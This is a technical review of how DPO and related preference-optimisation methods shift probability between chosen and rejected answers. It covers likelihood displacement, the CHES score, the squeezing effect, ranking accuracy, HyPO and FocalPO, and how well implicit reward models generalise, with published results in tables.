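The model ends up answering "Yes", even though the loss falls throughout and the chosen answer, "No", beats the rejected one, "Never", by an ever wider margin. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The remainder points more towards "Yes" than towards "No".

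In the toy model, "No" gains probability at first, while "Never" still has some to lose, and declines only later. Several groups have since found the same sequence in training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a DPO run in which the chosen answer's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls from the start. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, the chosen answer's implicit reward under DPO rises early and declines markedly after step 1,000. A small network that Yan and colleagues trained on four prompts and ten possible answers showed the same pattern. Displacement is therefore often a late phase of training, and stopping a run early may avoid it.

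### A similarity score for pairs

Razin and colleagues analysed how fast the chosen answer's probability falls in a simplified network, where training can change every hidden embedding and output vector directly, in the limit of very small steps. For one-token answers, the chosen token's log-probability falls faster when its output vector has a larger inner product with the rejected token's, as it does when the two tokens are similar. It also falls faster when the output vectors of the remaining tokens, weighted by their probabilities, align more closely with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. The tokens that align best with this difference gain the most, as "Yes" does in the toy model.

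In real models, the difference between the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens is often mostly at right angles to the chosen token's vector. For "No" against "Never" in Gemma-2B, Razin and colleagues found that the part of the difference along the vector for "No" had length 0.16, while the part at right angles to it had length 3.14. The part at right angles was longer in all six combinations of model and token pair that they measured. Since directions among output vectors tend to carry meaning, they argue that probability can easily shift to tokens whose meaning is unrelated or even opposite to that of the chosen one.

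For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. The exact formula weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. More than 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set all of them to one. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES(y_w, y_l) = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is the overlap between H_w and H_l minus the overlap of H_w with itself. This has the same form as the condition on the gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

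To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In the UltraFeedback runs, each group with higher CHES scores showed more displacement than the one below it. The chosen answers lost the most log-probability in the highest-scoring group and gained log-probability in the lowest. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits that turn one answer into the other and the inner product of the answers' last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

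Length accounts for some of this success. Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so the score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer. One high-scoring pair has 210 tokens in the chosen answer and 425 in the rejected one, while one low-scoring pair has 508 and 16. If every embedding were the same vector of length one, these pairs would score about +45,000 and −250,000 from length alone. Razin and colleagues did not test the length difference as a rival predictor, but they did define a version of the score that uses averages instead of sums, and they used it to filter data.

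Training on pairs for other prompts can lower the chosen answer's probability further, for example when one prompt's chosen token is another prompt's rejected token. Razin and colleagues prove that this can also happen without such a conflict. Suppose a second pair involves two tokens quite different from those in the first, and that given the first prompt, the model already assigns a higher probability to the second pair's chosen token than to its rejected one. Training on the second pair then usually lowers the probability of the first prompt's chosen token.

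### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland found that when training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely, most of the probability moves to whatever was already most likely under the model. They called this the squeezing effect. The middle column of results below is for a single choice among four tokens, after one gradient step of size 1 on the scores to lower the log-probability of token D. The step raises every other token's score by that token's own probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase.

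| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing D down and C up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.14 |
| C (chosen) | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Lowering D's probability frees less than one percentage point, but A gains nine points, mostly from B and C. The chosen token loses almost half its probability. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses this effect in its abstract to explain why running DPO for too long on answers from other sources makes even the desired outputs less likely.

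Razin and colleagues object that the explanation leaves out the other half of the DPO update, the upward push on C. As the last column shows, adding it cancels the changes to the scores of A and B, and C more than doubles. They prove that in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, with single-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding, the chosen answer cannot lose probability. Its probability can fall only if the hidden embeddings change during training, as they do in real networks.

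The objection is weaker for whole answers because the two pushes cancel only when they act on the same next-token choice. After the answers first differ, the downward push acts in contexts that occur only in the rejected answer, where no upward push directly opposes it. Squeezing can then occur in those contexts and spread to others through shared parameters. The two accounts are therefore compatible, because squeezing describes the effect of the downward push and similarity determines how far that effect spreads.

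*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already rates as bad. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected answer's gradient remains large and noisy. The study attributes the problem to this unregulated gradient, not to an inherent flaw in preference optimisation. The condition on the gradients allows for both this explanation and the earlier finding that similar pairs do the damage, because g_w · g_l can be large either when the two gradients point the same way or when the rejected answer's gradient is very long. If both explanations hold, a filter that removes only similar pairs would leave easy negatives in the data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, the reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, and defines a score for each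 token that identifies harmful ones before an update.

### Why the loss does not determine where the probability goes

These mechanisms depend on the network, but the loss does not depend on where the lost probability goes, as Rafailov and colleagues show in their work on over-optimisation. Suppose a vector has one entry for every possible answer to every prompt, and each entry is the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the tuned model and under the reference model. A training pair involves two entries, and the loss uses only the difference between them. DPO then amounts to logistic regression with one row of data per pair, each containing a +1 for the chosen answer, a −1 for the rejected one and zeros everywhere else.

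There are far more possible answers than pairs, so the vector of log-probabilities can change in many ways without changing the difference between the chosen and rejected answers in any pair. These changes form the null space of the data. For example, lowering the log-probabilities of both answers in a pair by 5 nats leaves every difference the same, provided that neither answer appears in another pair and that the lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset.

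The paper's smallest example has one prompt, three possible answers and two contradictory labels. The first answer is preferred to the second in one label, and the order is reversed in the other. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, the combined loss is lowest when the trained model does too. The distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both satisfy this. So does (0, 0, 1) in the limit, where the model always gives the third answer, even though the data contains no information about it. The example uses contradictory labels so that the loss has a minimum a model can reach. With a single uncontradicted pair, a model can always reduce the loss further by raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's.

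*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion by analysing a single training step. If an answer never appears in the dataset, DPO gets no preference signal for it. If an answer does appear, DPO raises its probability when its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance implied by the model's current implicit rewards. An answer that people prefer 70% of the time can therefore lose probability once the model's rewards imply 90%. This drop corrects the model's overconfidence and does not require interference between answers.

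To see how this freedom affects training, Rafailov and colleagues built a small tree-shaped decision task. A model chooses one of three actions, three times in a row, which gives 27 possible paths. Each path represents an answer made of three tokens. They first fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three of the paths. They then trained it on a single preference between two of those three, using DPO, IPO or SLiC (a variant with a hinge loss) and three values of β from 0.01 to 0.5.

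All three methods tended to move a significant share of the probability to paths outside the data, and the trend was similar for every β. DPO's results were noisy, with the preferred path keeping much of its probability in some runs but not in others. Rafailov and colleagues take this variation as further evidence that the loss has many solutions. They deliberately used very little data to exaggerate the effect, and the shares can't be assumed to hold for a language model. The task does show that displacement requires neither a large network nor natural language.

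The explanations differ on which answers should gain probability. Yan and colleagues expect it to disperse randomly among answers outside the dataset. Under the squeezing account, it goes to the most likely outputs. Razin and colleagues expect it to go to answers whose representations align with the difference between those of the chosen and rejected answers. Random dispersal has the least support. In the tree task, the displaced probability ended up on a few paths, and the small network that Yan and colleagues used had only two answers outside its data, too few to distinguish dispersal from concentration. Razin and colleagues say it is hard to predict which kinds of answers will gain probability when real models write whole answers.

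### Tests with a single token

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. To find out which occurs, they tested the simplest form of the training problem. Each prompt contained a statement and asked the model to reply in one token whether it would say something like it. After SFT on 1,000 prompts, they ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with one chosen and one rejected token. They repeated this for up to ten prompts per setting and kept only runs in which the loss fell at every step. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over runs.

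| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in the chosen token | Similar tokens that gained | Different or opposite tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" | None |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variant of "no" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" | None |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no" | "Yes", "Yeah" |
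| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" | None |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets, answers with many tokens or the initial SFT. This experiment shows that none of these is necessary for it. When Llama-3-8B was trained without SFT to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" still fell from 0.94 to 0.10. IPO produced smaller falls in most settings.

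The most striking result in the table, the fall in the probability of "Yes" to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, is also one of the least harmful. Nearly all of the lost probability went to "yes" and to "yes" with a space in front, which tokenisers treat as separate tokens, so a user would have noticed only a change in capitals or spacing. Tokens opposite in meaning to the chosen one gained probability when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never".

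The falls also look more permanent than they were, because each is the largest drop between any two training steps and can start from a peak reached during training. The detailed results record how much probability the leading tokens had gained since the start. In four of the six settings, the chosen token was more probable after 100 steps than before training. These were "Yes" over "No" in OLMo-1B, both settings in Gemma-2B, and "Sure" over "Yes" in Llama-3-8B. The shifts to opposite tokens were also mostly brief. With "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but after 25 steps a variant of "no" had gained 0.90. The tests show that DPO can temporarily reverse a model's answer while the loss falls steadily, but they are weaker evidence that the reversal lasts.

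### Training a model to refuse

A second experiment by Razin and colleagues produced lasting harm. They tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to each of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark. An automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the winner. The researchers trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

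Because the models already refused so often, more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After one pass of DPO over the training prompts, refusals fell from 80.5% to 54.8% of Gemma's answers and from 74.4% to 33.4% of Llama's. They fell similarly on the test prompts. When Llama was asked again for the pyramid-scheme email, it wrote it, even though both training answers for that prompt had been refusals. Nothing in the training favoured helpfulness over refusal, so the usual trade-off between the two cannot explain the result.

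The two models had written their own training answers, so a mismatch with answers from elsewhere was not the cause either. The likely cause is the same as in the test with "No" and "Never". Training a model to prefer one refusal to another pushes it along the difference between them, which contains little of what makes either a refusal. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of harmful answers.

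Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate they tried that kept training stable, which was 50 times the rate in their other DPO tests. A developer who uses a lower rate may get less displacement from the same data.

They then tried three ways to prevent the harm. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, about 18 of roughly 370. The second replaced the data with "gold" pairs, each containing a human-labelled refusal and harmful answer from a variety of models. The third added an SFT term to the loss. The table gives the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability on the training prompts, in nats.

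| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |

Filtering made the models refuse more often, although it did not stop displacement. The chosen refusals still lost 46 and 28 nats, which made each of them many billions of times less likely, so the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. Adding the SFT term raised the probability of the chosen refusals but improved the refusal rate less than filtering did. In this experiment, the chosen answer's log-probability was a poor guide to whether the model behaved as intended, and the contrast between the answers in each pair mattered more.

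Most of the pairs that the filter kept contained one refusal and one harmful answer, while pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to score higher. Keeping up to 15% of the data gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more was kept. Training on fewer pairs could by itself explain why refusals fell less, but not why they rose.

### When displacement does harm

The danger of displacement depends on how many good answers a prompt has. A request for a recipe has many, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. Razin and colleagues suggest this as a reason why DPO had often lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. DPO had also improved many models at following general instructions, which they take as a sign that displacement there is often benign, and they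 do not claim that catastrophic displacement is common. The summarisation results of Rafailov and colleagues also suggest that displacement can be benign, since some decline accompanied better summaries.

Work from 2026 still treats displacement as a defect to be fixed. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as DPO's tendency to take the probabilities of both answers to zero, and looks for losses that resist it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue and cites the refusal experiment, but questions whether developers should discard the pairs that cause it. A pair that is unsuitable for a margin-based loss may still contain useful local information. For instance, one can make small random changes to a model's parameters and see which of them both raise the chosen answer's probability and lower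 the rejected one's, two movements that the DPO loss does not test separately.

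## Does training on preference pairs correct wrong rankings?

A model can rank a pair correctly even if the chosen answer has lost probability, provided the rejected answer loses enough to become less likely than the chosen one. This seldom happens in practice. Chen and colleagues measured likelihood ranking accuracy for more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. On most datasets, the preference-tuned models scored below 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

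The table shows results on two of the datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers compared answers written by a company's chat models. In Alpaca Farm, four people voted on each pair. The table also includes GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, for comparison.

| Model | HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF, length-corrected | Alpaca Farm | Alpaca Farm, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
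| Zephyr-7B after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |
| Tulu-2-7B after SFT | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tulu-2-7B after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, pretrained | 46.3% | 52.1% | 42.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, after RLHF | 46.2% | 52.0% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-2 | 46.0% | 49.9% | 40.2% | 50.2% |

Ranking accuracy rose in six of the twelve before-and-after comparisons and fell in the other six, always by less than two points. A sample of 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these results are no evidence that preference training improved the rankings.

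The models did much better on one synthetic dataset, where most exceeded 90% after length correction. But pretrained models did about as well there as tuned ones, so preference training doesn't explain the high scores.

Developers often don't publish their training data, and some of these models had probably not been trained on the pairs Chen and colleagues used to test them. Zephyr's preference data, however, is known to come from UltraFeedback, which has four answers to each prompt. Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the model put all four in the right order, which would happen 4.2% of the time by chance. Zephyr got 1.5% of prompts right before DPO and 1.8% after it. This test is much stricter than ordering two answers, but training made little difference even on the dataset used for it.

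### What perfect training would achieve

Low accuracy might simply result from keeping the model close to the reference model. To test this, Chen and colleagues derived the ranking that a perfectly trained model would have.

Suppose that a share α of people prefer the chosen answer, that Bradley-Terry holds and that the training data contains the true α. DPO's loss is then lowest when the model's predicted chance of the chosen answer winning equals α. That chance is σ(margin), so

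margin = log(α / (1 − α))

Substituting this into the identity that links the margin to the two answers' probabilities gives

log(π\*(y_w | x) / π\*(y_l | x)) = log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) + (1/β) × log(α / (1 − α))

RLHF leads to the same formula, because under Bradley-Terry the difference in reward is also log(α / (1 − α)). With 80% agreement, the odds are 4 to 1, and log 4 is 1.39. At a β of 0.1, perfect training therefore shifts the log-probability ratio by 13.9 nats towards the chosen answer, which corrects any smaller error in the reference model's ranking. The shift is only 4.1 nats with 60% agreement and 0.4 with 51%. A perfectly trained model can therefore still rank some pairs wrongly, because its rankings depend on the reference model's probabilities as well as people's preferences.

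Chen and colleagues applied the formula to Alpaca Farm, whose individual votes give an estimate of α. They didn't know the β used for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10.

| Model | Measured accuracy | Lowest ideal | Median ideal | Highest ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67% | 93% | 100% |
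| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

Length correction raised the measured accuracies to 53% or 54%, and the median ideal accuracies were then between 73% and 98%. Chen and colleagues call the difference between measured and ideal accuracy the alignment gap, which ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

The ideal figures are probably too high. When all four raters agreed, the calculation used a disagreement rate of one in a thousand, which gives a shift of 69 nats at a β of 0.1. Four votes are weak evidence for a rate that low. If the true agreement rate were five in six, the shift would be 16 nats.

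The 90% minimum for Zephyr is also surprising. It is for a β of 10, at which even a unanimous pair moves by only 0.7 nats. Zephyr's SFT model already ranked 41.5% of the pairs correctly, so to reach 90%, it would have to misrank almost half of all pairs by less than 0.7 nats. Log-probabilities of whole answers usually differ by much more. The formula is sound, but the size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table.

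### Few pairs change order during training

Chen and colleagues then tracked how DPO affected individual pairs. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. At intervals, they sampled 1,000 training pairs and checked whether the reference model and the current model ranked each pair correctly.

In the Pythia run described in most detail, the loss fell steadily and the margin grew, except on pairs that went from the right order to the wrong one. But when held-out loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched to the right one. Most of the improvement came from wider margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

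Longer training eventually corrected the rankings of more training pairs, but by then the held-out loss had been rising for some time, the usual sign of overfitting. Most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest held-out loss after the first of five passes through the data. A developer who stops there, as most would, keeps nearly all of the reference model's ranking errors.

All of these runs used one dataset, and the models are old. The result is still informative because the models were tested on the pairs they were training on, which is an easy test.

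Training can also introduce errors. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) includes a toy problem with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single adjustable parameter. The data contained 50 comparisons between the first and third answers but only five for each of the other two pairs. After DPO, the model gave the answers probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so the best answer had become the least likely. The average reward was 0.895, lower than choosing at random would give. Two variants, IPO and DPOP, produced the same wrong order.

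When every pair had ten comparisons, DPO raised the average reward instead. One parameter cannot fit all three comparisons independently, so the most common comparison has the most influence. A language model has billions of parameters but must also share them among all its answers, and developers rarely balance how often each kind of comparison occurs.

### How low must the loss fall?

Chen and colleagues' threshold theorem explains how the loss can keep falling while the order stays wrong. Let c be the reference model's error on a pair, meaning the number of nats by which it favours the rejected answer:

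c = log(π_ref(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_w | x))

The identity between the margin and the probabilities then becomes

log(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) = margin / β − c

The tuned model ranks the pair correctly when the left-hand side is at least zero, which means that the margin must be at least βc. Since the loss is −log σ(margin) and falls as the margin grows, the ranking is correct if and only if

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

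The formula for perfect training leads to a matching condition. A perfectly trained model ranks the pair correctly only if the share of people who prefer the chosen answer is at least σ(βc). For a β of 0.1, the two conditions are:

| Reference error c (nats) | Loss must be at or below | Agreement needed under perfect training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.644 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.474 | 62% |
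| 10 | 0.313 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |

A drop in loss from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.4 would correct a ranking error of 5 nats but not one of 10. To correct an error of 50 nats, the loss must fall to about a hundredth of its starting value. Over a 200-token answer, 50 nats is only a quarter of a nat per token. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs with the largest errors were substantially longer than the easy ones.

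The theorem is pure algebra and does not predict how far training will go. Because c depends only on the reference model, a developer can use it to identify the hard pairs before training. The theorem also explains why average loss is a poor measure of ranking. When Chen and colleagues plotted loss against c at the best checkpoint, the correctly ranked pairs were mostly those the reference model had already ranked correctly.

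The last column of the table suggests that weak agreement about the better answer is a separate source of difficulty. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the difference between the two answers' quality ratings. In about half of the pairs, the ratings differed by less than one point. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Training on pairs with small differences was slower and produced smaller margins and lower win rates than training on pairs with large differences.

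Pang and colleagues got better results when they ran SFT on the chosen answers from the closest pairs instead of running DPO on those pairs. That may improve what the model writes, but SFT alone does not train a model to rank pairs.

Switching to the IPO loss does not remove the problem. IPO trains the model towards a fixed change of 1/(2τ) nats in the log-ratio between the two answers, where τ is a constant set by the developer. If τ is 0.1, the target is 5 nats, so any pair with a reference error above 5 nats stays in the wrong order even when the IPO loss is zero. Chen and colleagues suggest a larger target, or one adjusted to the reference error of each pair.

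### The push fades before the order changes

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, trace the difficulty to the gradient. The weight that DPO gives a pair, σ(−margin), shrinks as the margin grows, whether or not the tuned model ranks the pair correctly. They call this premature satisfaction.

In their example, β is 1 and the reference model favours the rejected answer by 3 nats. Training has reduced that gap to 1 nat, so the order is still wrong, but the margin is already 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.12.

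How much this matters depends on β. At β = 0.1, a pair with a 50-nat error has a weight of only 0.007 by the time its order is about to change. At β = 0.01, the weight is still 0.38. The pair keeps more of its weight when β is small, but the model still has to shift it by the same 50 nats.

One response is to use a better reference model. Yuan and colleagues tested three reference models based on Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback training pairs. Stronger models made fewer errors, but the best still favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs. They had tuned that model with the method from *SimPO* (2024), which trains on the average log-probability per token and uses no reference model.

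Their own fix, HyPO, changes one term of the DPO loss. Write Δ for the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × (Δ_tuned − Δ_ref))

HyPO loss = −log σ(β × (Δ_tuned − max(0, Δ_ref)))

HyPO and DPO have the same loss when the reference model ranks the pair correctly. When it ranks the pair incorrectly, HyPO replaces the reference model's preference with zero. The trained model then ranks the pair correctly once the loss falls below 0.693, however large the reference model's error was, and the pair's weight stays above 0.5 until then. In the 50-nat example with a β of 0.1, the weight just before the ranking is corrected is about 75 times its value under DPO.

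Yuan and colleagues compared the losses by training the same Llama-3-8B SFT model on UltraFeedback with each one. They measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, without correcting for length. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with a GPT-4 baseline's answers. The length-controlled version adjusts for judges' bias towards long answers.

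| Training | Likelihood ranking accuracy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 56.3% | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| HyPO | 60.4% | 28.8% | 28.5% |

HyPO did better on every measure with almost no extra computing time, but it still left about 40% of the pairs in the wrong order. The fading weight can't have been the only obstacle, because β was 0.01 in the DPO and HyPO runs. At that value, the weight falls below 0.05 before the order changes only when the reference error exceeds about 300 nats. Many pairs probably stayed wrong because a single pass through the data did not move them far enough.

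The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO's benchmark scores, comes from a stronger version of HyPO that also uses a SimPO-tuned reference model and requires an extra 10 nats on every pair. In the Llama-3 tests, the change to the loss accounted for about half of the gain in win rate.

The stronger version had a higher average than DPO on six general tests in three of the four settings that Yuan and colleagues tried. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored lower than DPO in three of the four. With the Llama-3-8B base model, it scored 49.7% and DPO scored 54.7%.

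HyPO has two further weaknesses. First, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, the reference model is sometimes right and the label wrong, in which case HyPO pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer. Second, the reference model may favour a rejected answer merely because it is shorter, and HyPO then treats this as an error to correct.

On these pairs, HyPO works like a loss with no reference model and no length correction. In the SimPO experiments, removing the length correction from a loss with no reference model led the model to write long, repetitive text. HyPO keeps the reference model for the remaining pairs, which should limit this problem. Still, with Mistral-7B-Instruct, HyPO raised the raw win rate from 31.4% to 47.9% but the length-controlled win rate only from 35.1% to 38.9%, a pattern that longer answers would produce.

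### An opposite remedy also works

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, started from the same finding that DPO seldom corrects wrong rankings, and concluded that training should give them less weight. They multiply the loss on each pair by p^0.05, where p is σ(margin), the model's predicted chance that the chosen answer wins. This slightly reduces the weight of pairs with a negative margin. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.2% under DPO to 54.7%.

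They also tried the reverse, putting more weight on the misranked pairs, and it did worse than DPO. The comparison was lopsided, though, because the reverse version multiplied the loss by 1 − p, a far stronger adjustment than p^0.05.

FocalPO and HyPO adjust the weights of different pairs, so they don't contradict each other, although they appear to. Liu and colleagues count a pair as misranked if its implicit rewards are in the wrong order. Before training, all implicit rewards are zero, so by this definition the reference model misranks no pairs. HyPO acts on pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly by likelihood, and many of these soon have a positive implicit reward margin.

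In Yuan and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, FocalPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.2%, compared with 28.8% for the basic version of HyPO. Both beat DPO by a few points, although FocalPO gives less weight to difficult pairs and HyPO gives them more. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that correcting rankings improved the answers.

### Is likelihood the right measure?

Likelihood ranking accuracy probably makes DPO look worse than it is, most obviously because answer length affects the score. On the test pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit replies, every model that Chen and colleagues tested, including GPT-2, scored between 23% and 25%. Random ranking would score about 50%, so something must systematically favour the rejected answers. The likely cause is that the chosen answers tend to be longer, which lowers their total likelihood.

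Correcting for length raised the Reddit scores to between 41% and 45% and the HH-RLHF scores to about 50%. Length can therefore explain why accuracy falls below chance, but not why it isn't well above chance. Similarly, in the SimPO experiments, almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly were in the wrong order by average log-probability per token.

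Total probability favours short answers, but correcting for this by averaging log-probability over tokens introduces the opposite bias. In a DPO-tuned model, longer answers tended to have higher average log-probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Neither measure therefore isolates quality.

Even with a perfect correction for length, ranking accuracy would not measure how well a model writes. Chen and colleagues note that a model could classify preference pairs very well and still produce poor text. A model could also write well despite ranking pairs wrongly, because it may give both answers in a pair a negligible probability if it would phrase its own answer differently. Their order then hardly affects users.

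The deepest objection comes from DPO's theory, in which the implicit reward is the estimate of quality. Likelihood combines that estimate with how common the text was under the reference model. A stock phrase can remain more likely than a better but unusual answer even after perfect training. Judged by implicit reward, the same kinds of models do much better. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, scored DPO-tuned models both ways:

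| Model | Implicit-reward accuracy | Accuracy using the tuned model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 76.1% | 61.3% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4% | 64.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3% | 66.8% |

All 14 models in the comparison lost between 4.5 and 18 points of accuracy without the reference model. The benchmark's designers made the chosen answers no longer than the rejected ones, which removes the length disadvantage that likelihood usually has. This may be why Tulu's likelihoods did better here than on Alpaca Farm.

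*RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors without being misled by style, found a similar difference. Four DPO models that shared a reference model scored between 57.5% and 62.1% when the reward calculation included the reference model, and between 44.6% and 54.4% when it didn't.

DPO had therefore taught these models something about which answers people prefer, but this often showed only in how the probabilities had changed from the reference model's, not in their final order. A developer who has both models can use that change to score existing answers, but only with the right reference model. When RewardBench substituted a similar one, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing. Users, however, get their answers from the tuned model alone, which may still have ranking errors from the reference model.

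## Does the learned order hold for answers outside the training pairs?

The implicit rewards of DPO-tuned models did well enough on *RewardBench* to show that some of what the models learned carries over to new answers. The extent of this matters because developers also use the implicit reward to score answers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how to split this reward into scores for single tokens or steps, which then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The method needs labels only for whole answers, which cost less than labels for every step.

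A natural baseline for a preference-optimised model is an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, starting from the same language model and using the same Bradley-Terry loss. The two models then differ only in how they compute the score. Such comparisons usually use fixed test answers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both types of reward model separately on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two chatbots. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three training sets.

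| Starting model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

Explicit and implicit reward models did about equally well on the familiar datasets, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the unfamiliar datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward trailed by 3 points on average under distribution shift, and by 7 at most.

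On unfamiliar data, accuracy fell by an average of 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the explicit one across all nine combinations of model and training set. Switching to an explicit model therefore avoids only about a fifth of the loss.

There were also exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena, the smallest of the three training sets, Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored about a point higher than the explicit model on two of the five other datasets. It also scored higher on *RewardBench*, at 60.1% to 56.3%, but after training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored higher on *RewardBench*, at 69.4% to 63.8%.

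Other datasets differ from the training set in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also ran tests with Gemma-2B that changed one at a time. To change only the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new answers with two versions of Llama-3-8B and had GPT-4 label them. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model in both tests.

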